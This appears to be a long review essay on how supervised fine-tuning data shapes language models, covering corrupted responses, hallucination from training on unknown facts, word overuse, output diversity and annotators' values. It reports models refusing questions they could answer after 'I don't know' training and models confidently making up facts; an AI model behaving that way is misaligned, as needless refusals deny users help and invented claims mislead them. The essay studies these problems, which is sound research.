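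The random mismatches did little harm at first. Models were slow to learn to give irrelevant answers, and accuracy fell gradually from about 80% to almost nothing as the share of mismatches approached 100%. The contradictory responses were easier to learn. Many models picked up the pattern when only a quarter of the pairs showed it, and average accuracy fell to about 25% at high levels. Larger models learned to contradict more reliably than smaller ones, so using a more capable model doesn't protect against a consistent fault. However, the experiment compared each model with itself before this extra training, so it doesn't separate the effect of the bad pairs from the effect of further fine-tuning.

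Evidence from mathematics is more mixed. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, put errors in 10% to 100% of GSM8K solutions and trained a one-billion-parameter model on them. Each run used one of six types of error seen in a model's own mistakes, and software carried the error through the later steps. With correct solutions, the model solved 43.6% of the test problems in two attempts. When every solution was faulty, it solved 13.8% on average. Replacing a number with a random one did less damage than the other errors, such as swapping multiplication and division. This fits the prediction, but arithmetic slips of random size did about as much damage as the consistent mistakes.

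A larger model can be harmed too, but the best-known attempt to find a threshold is hard to interpret. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about coding, finance, health or law, of which 10% to 90% were correct. Performance was poor when most of the examples were wrong and largely recovered once half were correct. The paper is inconsistent about smaller amounts of bad data. According to the abstract, 10–25% incorrect examples "dramatically degrade" performance, but according to the results section, the effect is insignificant. The researchers also did not fine-tune a model on only correct examples, because they used the original GPT-4o as their 100% point. Some of the fine-tuned models also behaved badly outside the subject of their training.

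None of these three experiments used an error rate below 10%, so they don't show how much harm a few per cent of bad responses would do.

Errors in prompts are much less serious. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, deleted, shuffled, replaced or misspelled words in the instructions of a 122,806-pair collection and left the responses alone. Even when they damaged every instruction, models with 7 to 72 billion parameters scored about as well on standard tests as those trained on clean ones. On a test of general knowledge, the largest Llama model scored 78.1% after training on clean instructions and 78.6% after training on damaged ones. The passages accompanying the instructions were intact, so a model could often infer the task from them. OpenAssistant's ban on typing errors in prompts therefore probably did little to improve the model, and PLLuM probably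 did no harm by allowing informal prompts.

### What later training can repair

Misra and colleagues then trained the models they had fine-tuned on faulty solutions with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Accuracy returned to about 60% regardless of the share of solutions that had been faulty, almost exactly the level reached after training on correct ones. A model's accuracy after SFT barely predicted its accuracy after reinforcement learning.

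Some models did better after less SFT. The researchers wrote eight three-line examples that showed the layout of a solution but contained wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After reinforcement learning, a model fine-tuned on these examples reached 69.3%, one fine-tuned on thousands of correct solutions reached 60.7%, and one that skipped SFT reached 35.0%. This is good evidence for a narrow version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, in which the model learns the format from SFT and the skill from later training.

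The repair depended on an answer key, which let software check every solution and reward the correct ones. A request for advice about a difficult colleague has none, and if the annotators who wrote the faulty responses also judge the model's output, they may reward the same faults. Misra and colleagues also used only one small model and one type of problem.

### Writers who disagree

Inconsistency between writers is the hardest of the three faults to study, because each response may be good on its own. A model that includes a warning in only half of its answers about a medicine can still get full marks on a test that scores each answer separately.

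The evidence is mostly indirect. Meta's developers found that pairs from different vendors led to "markedly different" performance, but vendors may differ in skill as well as in their idea of a good answer. In preliminary experiments for LIMA, Zhou and colleagues found that a consistent response format generally improved the model. They suspected that acknowledging the question first helped the model reason. If so, the particular format mattered as well as its consistency.

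The comparison by Lei and colleagues includes SCAR, a method that prefers responses with a consistent style. Choosing training data with SCAR instead of at random raised the HumanEval score from 73.8% to 75.0%, a difference of two problems. On a second set of programming problems, the score rose from 68.5% to 70.6%, but the two methods tied under stricter checks. The gain is small, and it comes from training on code written by models.

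Researchers could test the effect of disagreement between writers directly by giving two equally skilled groups the same prompts but opposite rules, for example on when to add a warning. They could then train one model on each group's responses and a third on a mixture, and ask each model the same questions many times. If the third model switched between the two rules but answered as accurately as the others, the cause would have to be the disagreement, not the quality of the writing.

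## Can a correct answer teach a model to make things up?

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 lecture that training a model on true answers can lead it to produce false ones if the training answers depend on information the model lacks. Researchers call plausible but false statements from a model hallucinations. A reviewer can check whether a training answer is true, but can't check whether the model had the information needed to produce it.

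The Decoder reports two of his examples. If a base model's pretraining text covered Star Wars, a pair that calls it science fiction teaches the model to state something it has already learned. If the text never mentioned *Solo*, the Han Solo spin-off film, a pair that names the film teaches the model to answer even when it doesn't know the answer. Careful writing doesn't prevent this, because writers usually don't know what the model learned in pretraining.

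The people a model is trained to imitate may also know less than it does. Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) points out that the model will then act as if it were equally ignorant. Gao considered this less dangerous than the overconfidence a model learns from better-informed people.

### Four questions

Suppose a base model knows the answers to the first two questions below but not the last two. The writer looks up *Solo* and admits not knowing the second or fourth answer.

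| Question | Known to the model? | Writer's response | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What genre is Star Wars? | yes | "Science fiction" | stating a fact the model can recall |
| Who founded Science of Mind? | yes | "I'm not sure" | withholding a fact the model can recall |
| What is the spin-off film about Han Solo called? | no | "Solo" | naming a title without any basis |
| Where is Benedict located? | no | "I don't know" | admitting ignorance |

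The fourth response suits the model only because the writer happens to lack the same fact. Ordinary review would make matters worse, because a reviewer would probably accept the third pair, which is true and complete, and send back the fourth.

Suppose that before training on the third pair, the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 80% and spreads the other 20% evenly over 1,000 plausible titles. The right title then has a probability of 0.0002 and a loss of 8.52. Training can lower the loss by making this one title more likely, which amounts to memorising a fact. It can also raise the total probability of naming a title from 20% to 90%, still spread evenly over the 1,000 titles. The loss then falls to 7.01, although the model has learned nothing about Han Solo, and the model can also become more likely to guess on other questions it can't answer.

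*Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) limits the argument to requests for knowledge. The argument doesn't apply to summaries, where the prompt supplies the facts, or to stories. One reader objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, hallucinations fell from GPT-3's level after SFT and rose again after reinforcement learning. But Ouyang and colleagues measured hallucination on tasks such as summarisation, which the argument doesn't cover.

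### Sorting facts by what a model knows

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They used short questions about people, places and works, derived from the database Wikidata. To measure the model's knowledge, they asked each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers.

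| Category | Model's answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | most likely answer always right | 24% |
| Maybe known | most likely answer sometimes right | 23% |
| Weakly known | most likely answer never right, but some samples right | 17% |
| Unknown | never right | 36% |

They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown questions, all with correct answers. The model learned the unknown pairs much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known pairs but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown pairs from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, when the model reproduced every training answer, the unknown pairs clearly lowered its accuracy on new questions, and a larger share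 of them lowered it more.

A simple formula describes the relationship well:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and the other two numbers count the known and unknown pairs the model has learned so far. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about four percentage points. For such a set, measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell, though less steeply, on kinds of questions absent from the training set.

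The model also got worse at recalling facts it had known well. When every training pair was unknown to the model, its accuracy on highly known facts was 95.6% at the best stopping point but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. Fifty passes is unusually many, but OpenAI trained InstructGPT for 16, which is also past the best stopping point in this experiment.

Training only on highly known facts wasn't the best choice either, giving 40.5% accuracy against 43.6% for training on "maybe known" facts, because practice on half-remembered facts made the model better at recalling similar ones. This gives some support to PLLuM's use of knowledge pairs to reinforce pretraining, as long as the model already partly knows the facts.

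### What the guesses look like

Gekhman and colleagues mostly measured how much existing knowledge models lost. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied how a model responds to questions it never could answer. Their explanation extends the frequency matching in the lock-picking example. A model that can't connect unfamiliar questions to their individual answers can still lower its average loss by matching the overall mix of responses to such questions.

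One experiment fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice exam questions. In the first copy's training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second's, half were B and half were C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's guesses approached an even spread over all four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C. Both models still favored the right letter on familiar questions.

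A second experiment compared three training sets of trivia questions and responses. The first gave the correct answer to every question, and the model trained on it gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. The second gave "I don't know" as the response to unfamiliar questions, and the model trained on it increasingly admitted ignorance instead. The third had just as many "I don't know" responses but spread them across familiar and unfamiliar questions, and the model trained on it said "I don't know" about equally often for both. So asking annotators to admit ignorance in a fixed share of their responses won't help unless they do so for the unfamiliar questions.

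### Newer models, and a different explanation

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in three newer models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained on 8,000 well-known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. In the smallest model, accuracy on other well-known facts rose to 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed level.

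Their next experiment casts doubt on Schulman's explanation for this loss. They taught the model which country each made-up place was in, giving some places city-like names, such as Bergadena, and others random codes. Learning a million facts about the city-like names lowered accuracy on real places by up to 39 points, while learning a million facts about the codes lowered it by at most 4. If the model were learning a general habit of answering without knowledge, accuracy should have fallen by similar amounts in both cases. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with similar old ones, so that learning "Bergadena is in Greece" makes the model more likely to place Milan in Greece too.

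But the codes may not be a fair test. They look so unlike place names that the model could learn to guess about codes without changing how it treats cities. Names that mixed city-like parts with code caused an intermediate amount of harm, which is consistent with either explanation. Kaplan and colleagues also tested only facts the model had previously known. Interference may explain why the model forgets those facts, while Schulman's account, together with Kang and colleagues' evidence, explains how it answers questions whose answers it never knew.

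The mix of subjects matters as well as the total number of unknown facts. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used invented biographies with four facts about each person, such as a university and a year of birth. They first taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model some of the biographies. When they fine-tuned it on unknown facts of one type and known facts of the other three, accuracy on known facts of the affected type fell by more than half. The same number of unknown facts did much less harm if some known facts of that type stayed in the training set. These runs lasted only three passes through the data, so short training doesn't always prevent the problem. A company that fine-tunes a model on questions about its own unpublished products could create this situation.

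Dang and colleagues repeated key experiments on models of up to 32 billion parameters, which is still much smaller than the largest models. A larger model has usually learned more facts, so fewer of a generalist's answers will be new to it. But developers now pay specialists to answer questions that are difficult for their models, and those answers are likely to keep including facts the models haven't learned.

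### Checking what the model knows first

The most direct remedy is to test the base model before anyone writes examples, and leave out the facts it lacks. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, this removed most of the harm from long training. The testing took 170 model answers per question, more than 15 million in all, and the results applied to only one base model, so a developer who switches models has to test again.

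Long responses are harder to handle because one paragraph can mix facts the model knows with facts it doesn't. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) used 3,468 English prompts and responses from OpenAssistant. A separate model split each response into claims and wrote five questions about each factual claim. The base model, Qwen 3 with four billion parameters, then answered each question twice. It couldn't consistently recall about a fifth of the factual claims, so the separate model rewrote the responses without them.

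They then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The table compares their method with an older, cheaper one that removes claims the base model assigns a low probability. The last column is calculated from the percentages they report.

| Training responses | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' originals | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
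| Low-probability claims removed | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 |
| Claims the model can't recall removed | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 |

The new method removed more than three quarters of the false or unsupported claims, but also half of the supported ones, and the model refused half the requests. Most refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary model had made things up. The cheaper method removed only about a third of the false or unsupported claims, but it lost almost no useful information.

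### Teaching a model to admit ignorance

Instead of discarding an unknown question, a developer can keep it and change the response to "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues did this with a training set in which half the questions were unknown. At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all test questions, the change reduced wrong answers from 57% to 22% and correct answers from 43% to 36%.

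The harm can be much greater. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that accuracy on a trivia test fell from 45.05% to 28.57% after this kind of training, because the model refused questions it could have answered. Zhu and colleagues identify two causes. First, the training data can give an answer to one question and "I don't know" to a very similar one, so the model can't learn a clear boundary. Second, the model's abilities change during training. In one test, brief fine-tuning on facts the model already knew improved its answers to 69% of the questions on which it had done poorly. Training it to say "I don't know" to one of these questions teaches it to withhold an answer it can now give. Zhu and colleagues reduced needless refusals by dropping questions on which the model improved in a trial run and choosing clearer examples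 of known and unknown facts, but this adds another round of training and testing.

A less drastic option is to keep the answer and add a statement of confidence. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had models answer each training question once, then appended "I am sure" to the correct answer if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. Training on these examples usually made the models' confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, especially for the largest of the three models, which had 13 billion parameters. But the model still trains on facts it doesn't know, so the risk of interference remains.

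Whether a model admits ignorance may also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend putting the instruction in the system message.

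The order of training matters if a developer also teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that teaching safety refusals first and admissions of ignorance second substantially reduced general ability and correct answers, while the reverse order preserved both.

Developers can adjust how often a model refuses after training it. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes adding a special token to the start of each training response to mark it as a refusal or an answer. The trained model then refuses only if the probability of the refusal token exceeds a chosen threshold. A medical service could set a low threshold to get more refusals, and a quiz app could set a high one. Changing the threshold can't make the model better at telling which questions it knows the answer to.

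### Leaving new facts to other stages

Becker and colleagues consider SFT a poor way to add facts and recommend continued pretraining or retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Continued pretraining requires a lot of text about a fact for the model to learn it reliably, but a specialist may write the answer only once. Retrieval requires a suitable collection of documents and a search that finds the right document.

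If unknown facts remain in the pairs, a developer can still limit the harm they cause during SFT. Dang and colleagues added a small number of known facts near the end of training, which repaired much of the damage. Kaplan and colleagues updated only a model's attention layers, the parts that combine information from different positions in the text. In their test with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, the model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts. It kept 93% accuracy on old facts, compared with 78% after ordinary SFT.

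They also tried self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. The model learned the new facts almost as well as with ordinary SFT but lost only about two points on old ones. The developer has to run the earlier copy throughout training.

Self-distillation and attention-only training also reduced forgetting on 15,000 of Alpaca's synthetic pairs. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary SFT, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. A grading model chose the response over a reference answer 50.5% of the time for ordinary SFT, 52.3% for self-distillation and 47.2% for attention-only training. Attention-only training therefore protected known facts best but produced slightly worse answers.

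## How do writers' habits become the model's style?

Pęzik and colleagues needed fewer than 100 well-written emails to teach PLLuM's models Polish email punctuation. The models hadn't learned it reliably from pretraining, because the text included guides to writing Polish emails but also many emails that broke the guides' rules. From the well-written emails, the models learned to use a lowercase letter after the greeting and to leave out the comma between a closing phrase, such as *Pozdrawiam* ("Regards"), and the signature.

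Just a hundred emails were enough because they all punctuated the greeting the same way, even though their subjects and requests differed. It also helped that the model could already produce both the Polish and the English convention. If it gives the lowercase letter a probability of 50%, the loss on that letter is 0.69. Every email pushes the probability in the same direction, and at 95% the loss is 0.05. By contrast, a fact about replacing an electricity meter may appear in only one email, so the other 99 don't reinforce it.

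Patterns in the opening words, length and layout of responses recur whatever the subject, so a model is trained on them far more often than on any single fact. This fits Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that formatting errors largely disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as more were added.

### English habits in Polish emails

Models learn bad habits just as efficiently. Pęzik and colleagues give an example of a Polish email in the style of GPT-4 that asks a professor for an appointment. It opens with a literal translation of "I hope this message finds you in good health", which is routine in English but sounds wrong in Polish, and it follows English punctuation. A reviewer who checks only whether the email asks for the appointment would accept it. A model could learn the translated greeting from a hundred such emails as firmly as one learned the comma from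 PLLuM's emails.

PLLuM's later preference training brought back some of the English habits that SFT had removed, including the punctuation of emails. Annotators chose between responses from various open models, many trained mostly on English. An annotator who picks the more helpful of two emails also picks its punctuation, and the training data don't record the reason for the choice.

### Why answers get longer

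A model learns when to stop from the end-of-turn tokens in its training data. Suppose it gives this token the same probability, $q$, after every sentence. Its responses will then average $1/q$ sentences. If the training responses average ten sentences, the loss is lowest when $q$ is 1/10. A real model adjusts the probability to the request, so it can write a long essay and still name a capital city in one word. But it will learn to pad every kind of answer if the annotators do.

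Volunteers who edited Aya's short responses made them 40% longer on average. Some of those responses needed the added detail, but a model trained on the edited versions learns to write longer answers whether or not a question calls for them.

Preference training made PLLuM's models even wordier, including when a short answer would have been enough. Their scores on a test of Polish language and culture rose by 1.0 to 3.2 points at the same stage. Pęzik and colleagues suspect that length explains part of the gain, because the test checks whether an answer contains certain words. If each sentence has a 10% chance of including the required word, a three-sentence answer passes 27% of the time and an eight-sentence answer 57%, with no difference in knowledge.

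Judges who compare whole answers can make a similar mistake. LIMA's training responses averaged nearly 700 tokens, so length may help explain why GPT-4o preferred the model trained on them over the more accurate mathematics model.

Chatbots' formatting habits differ by developer. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) traces their em dashes to training on text in Markdown, a notation for headings and lists. Llama models used no em dashes, while GPT-4.1 used about seven per 1,000 words in long texts and barely fewer when told not to use them. Base models already had the tendency, and the fine-tuning procedure determined how strong it became.

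### Does "delve" come from the annotators?

According to a popular theory, chatbots overuse words such as "delve" because these words are common in the varieties of English spoken by the people who trained them, such as Nigerian English. This is true only if the words are more common in those varieties than in others, speakers of those varieties helped train the models, and their work caused the overuse.

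ChatGPT's overuse of certain words is well established. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for words that had become much more common since 2020 without an obvious reason. They kept the 21 that ChatGPT also overused. "Delves" rose from 0.2 to 14.4 occurrences per million words in PubMed abstracts between 2020 and 2024, and appeared 183 times per million in abstracts written by ChatGPT-3.5. The rate was about 3 per million or less in collections of news, Wikipedia pages and scientific abstracts, so ordinary pretraining text is an unlikely source of the overuse.

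The same study compared national varieties of English and found none that particularly favored the 21 words. This is evidence against the theory, but not strong evidence, because the samples for most varieties contain only about a million words. A word that people use twice per million words would appear about twice in such a sample. If speakers of one variety used it twice as often, it would appear about four times, but about one in seven samples from an ordinary variety would also contain it four or more times by chance.

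For *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), Juzek had GPT-4.1-mini complete up to 100,000 half-sentences from the news in each of 34 languages and compared the results with the original endings. Verbs meaning "emphasize" were among the most overused words in 24 of the languages, including Polish. Nigerian English could explain the overuse of a Polish verb only indirectly. As Juzek acknowledges, a preference learned from English feedback may carry over to words with similar meanings in other languages. The rankings of overused words also differed between developers. GPT-4.1-mini's ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with a Claude model's but only 0.46 with a Gemini model's.

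There is little evidence about where annotators live. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) cites other sources for its statement that companies often recruit them in poorer countries. One of those sources is about Kenyan workers whom OpenAI used to make ChatGPT less toxic, a task that doesn't necessarily involve writing responses or choosing between them. Knowing where annotators live also wouldn't show which words they preferred.

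Researchers know more about when the words enter. Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026), in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, had the base and fine-tuned versions of six models complete the same 42,000 PubMed abstracts. For each word they calculated

$$\text{shift} = \min(I - H,\ I - B) - \max(0,\ B - H)$$

where $H$, $B$ and $I$ are the shares of short passages containing the word in the human text, the base model's text and the fine-tuned model's text. If the shares are 10%, 12% and 20%, the shift is 8 − 2 = 6 percentage points. The score is high only when the fine-tuned model uses a word more than both people and the base model do. "Furthermore", "additionally" and "crucial" all ranked near the top, and all six families showed an overall shift after pretraining.

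In the companion paper, *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (2026), Juzek, Ming and Hernandez found that fine-tuning brought overall word use closer to human writing in five of the six model families. But when they counted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, fine-tuning moved four of the six further from human writing.

These comparisons can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training, because the fine-tuned versions had undergone both. Ming and colleagues acknowledge this, although they named their measure after preference training. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) also attributes chatbots' frequent use of emphatic self-correction to preference training, but concedes that it is extrapolating from studies of single words.

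Juzek and Ward tested preferences directly. In their first experiment, participants in India chose between abstracts with and without the overused words, and the result was inconclusive. The participants tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with chatbots. For the second experiment, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. Llama generated many versions of each abstract, and participants compared the version with the most overused words to the one with the fewest. Of the 4,039 ratings left after exclusions for inattention and haste, 52.4% favored the version with the most overused words.

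Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats every rating as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same 52.4%, and its published statistics imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The result is therefore only 1.5 standard errors from an even split, a difference that could easily happen by chance. Their reported significance test for the regression compares 52.4% with zero, not with 50%.

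A real preference of this size could still have a noticeable effect. In the standard reward model, 52.4% corresponds to a score difference of $\log(0.524/0.476)$, or about 0.096. With a penalty $\beta$ of 0.1, reinforcement learning at its optimum would multiply the odds of the richer version by $e^{0.96}$, or about 2.6. But the fine-tuned Llama used the verb "underscore" 29 times as often as the base model, so either training amplified the preference much more than this or something else contributed.

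The second experiment had no comparison group from Britain or the United States, so it couldn't show that place or dialect mattered. Juzek and Ward suggest other explanations. Annotators tend to be young, and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. People who skim unfamiliar text may also take impressive words as a sign of quality, wherever they live.

OpenAI investigated a similar habit with access to its own training records. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but two thirds of goblin mentions. The reward for sounding nerdy had favored creature words in 76% of the datasets the company audited. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy prompt as in responses with it.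 OpenAI later found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, because developers reuse models' responses as training pairs.

In this case, a habit that started with a reward could return through SFT in a later model without anyone's dialect being involved. Something similar may have happened with "delve", but outsiders would need the same kind of records to find out. The evidence so far points to training after the base stage, and the claim about annotators' English is still a guess.

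### A house style or many voices?

Consistency has advantages. A Polish office that drafts letters with a model wants the same punctuation every time, and reviewers can check a fixed layout quickly. For similar reasons, Zhou and colleagues kept a uniform tone in the responses they wrote for LIMA. But a model can also become uniform in ways nobody requested.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked this loss in Olmo 3, an open family of models with seven billion parameters. They generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows each change as a percentage of the base model's variety.

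| Version | Responses used for SFT | SFT | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | from two models | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | from many sources | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT on responses from two models removed much more variety than SFT on responses from many sources. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources, because the Instruct version started from the Think version after SFT, and the two datasets differed in other ways. Still, the broader data restored some of the variety that the narrower data had removed. The writers here were models, but responses from two people with similar habits might well have the same effect. However, preference training later removed most of the difference, so using more sources did not preserve variety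 in the final model.

Stories show the trade-off most clearly. A grading model rated the fully trained versions' stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time. But 16 stories from the base model were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, compared with about 2.6 after training. A teacher who asks a trained version for 16 stories therefore gets variations on two or three. The Think version's vocabulary became more varied even as its plots became more alike, so a reviewer who looks only for repeated phrases would miss the problem.

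Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers, so losing it was an improvement. On a set of programming problems, only 38% of the reduction remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted correct answers alone, so most of it came from making fewer mistakes. On a test of following instructions, 83% remained. Developers therefore have good reason to write guidelines that standardise details with one right convention, such as the comma in a greeting, while asking annotators to vary things that can be done well in many ways, such as the opening of a story.

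Recruiting more people may not add as much variety in style as it once did, because annotators now learn to imitate the style of models, which Pęzik and colleagues describe as a new register. Some may pick up that style before they are hired. Juzek found that the words GPT-4.1-mini overused most became more common in news writing in 26 of 34 languages between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. Their use rose by an average of 15% across all 34 languages, while the use of comparison words fell by 4.5%. The mix of news sites also changed, and chatbots may have partly written some of the articles, so it's unclear how much people changed their own writing. If they did change it, a demonstration written without any help can still pass on an earlier model's habits.

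## How far do writers and their guidelines set a model's values?

The training that teaches a model to punctuate Polish also teaches it when to give medical advice, whether to take sides on immigration and which requests to refuse. Researchers infer a model's values from such behaviour. The company or laboratory that commissions the instruction data influences these values through its guidelines, and writers use their own judgement where the guidelines don't cover a case. Some attitudes also come from the base model's pretraining text.

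A writer's judgement can diverge from the rules within a single answer. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, gave a professional writer outlines for answers to sensitive questions. One question was "My spouse hit me. How do I cover the scar?" The outline treated this as a request for medical advice, so the answer was supposed to recommend a licensed professional and avoid remedies such as essential oils. The writer responded to the violence instead and gave the number of a domestic violence hotline. The researchers' general position on abuse called for encouraging people to seek help, but the outline for this question didn't mention it.

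### Eighty answers written to order

Solaiman and Dennison, then at OpenAI, wanted to know how little text it would take to change GPT-3's behaviour in a chosen direction. They picked eight sensitive categories and wrote a position on each. For example, the model should not diagnose or prescribe, should be nonpartisan on politics unless human rights or the law were at stake, and should treat beauty as subjective.

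The researchers then wrote 80 questions. Seventy covered broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing, and ten targeted categories where GPT-3 had done badly. The hired writer answered each in 40 to 340 words. The researchers supplied outlines for the ten targeted questions, and they checked the other answers and changed them where necessary to fit the positions.

To test the result, they wrote five new questions per category and collected three answers to each question from every model. Three evaluators, who didn't know which model had produced an answer, rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched the positions. The table gives the averages for five of the eight categories.

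| Category | GPT-3 | After fine-tuning on the 80 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

Each average comes from only 15 answers. The ratings also measure whether the commissioner got what it asked for, which isn't the same as whether the answers improved. Asked "When should I propose?", GPT-3 recommended saving up for a ring. The fine-tuned model answered that there is no right time and that both partners should feel ready. Solaiman and Dennison preferred the second answer but acknowledged that its emphasis could impose Western beliefs about marriage.

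Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no similar question in the training set, so the model was not just repeating the writer's answers. The researchers suspect it drew on pretraining text that expressed the same attitudes. If so, training on the 80 answers mostly selected among views GPT-3 could already express, and the method would work less well for cultures that appear rarely in the pretraining text, as the researchers also warn.

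For comparison, they also fine-tuned GPT-3 on 100 passages of similar length from books and Wikipedia. This made the model's answers less toxic, but by less than fine-tuning on the 80 written answers did. But the passages didn't answer questions, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the values from the effect of the question-and-answer format.

The writer seems to have mattered too. In a first attempt, one of the researchers wrote the samples herself, and the model's output was as poor as the samples. The output also seemed more biased, though the researchers didn't investigate this. If it was, her thorough knowledge of the rules was not enough to convey them. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) draws attention to the human side of the method, including the values and experience of the engineers, writers and evaluators.

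### Instructions for xAI's tutors

Other companies have wanted their model to avoid a bias they see in competitors' models. In February 2025, Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* reported on internal documents from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and conversations with seven current and former employees. In one training document, xAI told its annotators, whom it calls tutors, to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The sample prompts included a question about whether it is possible to be racist against white people.

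According to CBS News, the documents also said that xAI's chatbot, Grok, shouldn't "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", but that it should avoid claiming both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. OpenAssistant's guidelines required at least two viewpoints whenever a user asked for an opinion, a rule volunteers could follow without deciding who was right. xAI's rule requires tutors to judge whether each side's case has merit, so it gives their own opinions more influence unless the documents settle every such case.

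The documents are good evidence of what xAI wanted from its tutors, but they don't show how much of that Grok learned. Grok's public answers can't settle this either, because they also depend on its pretraining data and xAI's system message.

### Who the writers are

OpenAI surveyed the contractors who worked on InstructGPT, and 19 of about 40 replied. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino (about four people), 22% Bangladeshi (about four) and 17% American (about three). Most of the OpenAssistant volunteers who answered a survey were men.

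Writers pass their group's values to a model only if they answer the prompts differently from other people and those differences survive the guidelines, screening and review. The writers' demographics alone therefore don't show that InstructGPT has Filipino and Bangladeshi values, or that OpenAssistant's models have the values of young male programmers. OpenAI selected contractors who agreed with its researchers about sensitive text, which probably removed some of the differences that the contractors' nationalities would suggest. Most prompts also leave little room for values. Only 0.9% of those in InstructGPT's SFT set, or about 115 of 12,725, were marked as sensitive.

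Even 115 sensitive prompts could affect a model's values, since Solaiman and Dennison changed GPT-3's answers with 80 texts. But their texts all followed one set of positions. If 40 people with different views answer the 115 prompts, their answers may partly cancel out, or the model may learn a mixture of their views.

Research on annotators' ratings gives only weak support for the first step. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reviews studies that disagree on whether people's backgrounds help explain how they judge texts. Several studies predicted ratings better after adding demographic information, but didn't check whether a label identifying each annotator would have worked as well. If it would, the differences may lie more between individuals than between groups. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes an earlier experiment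 that fine-tuned a Llama model to predict individuals' ratings. The model did better than models given only the text, but the demographic descriptions didn't improve its predictions.

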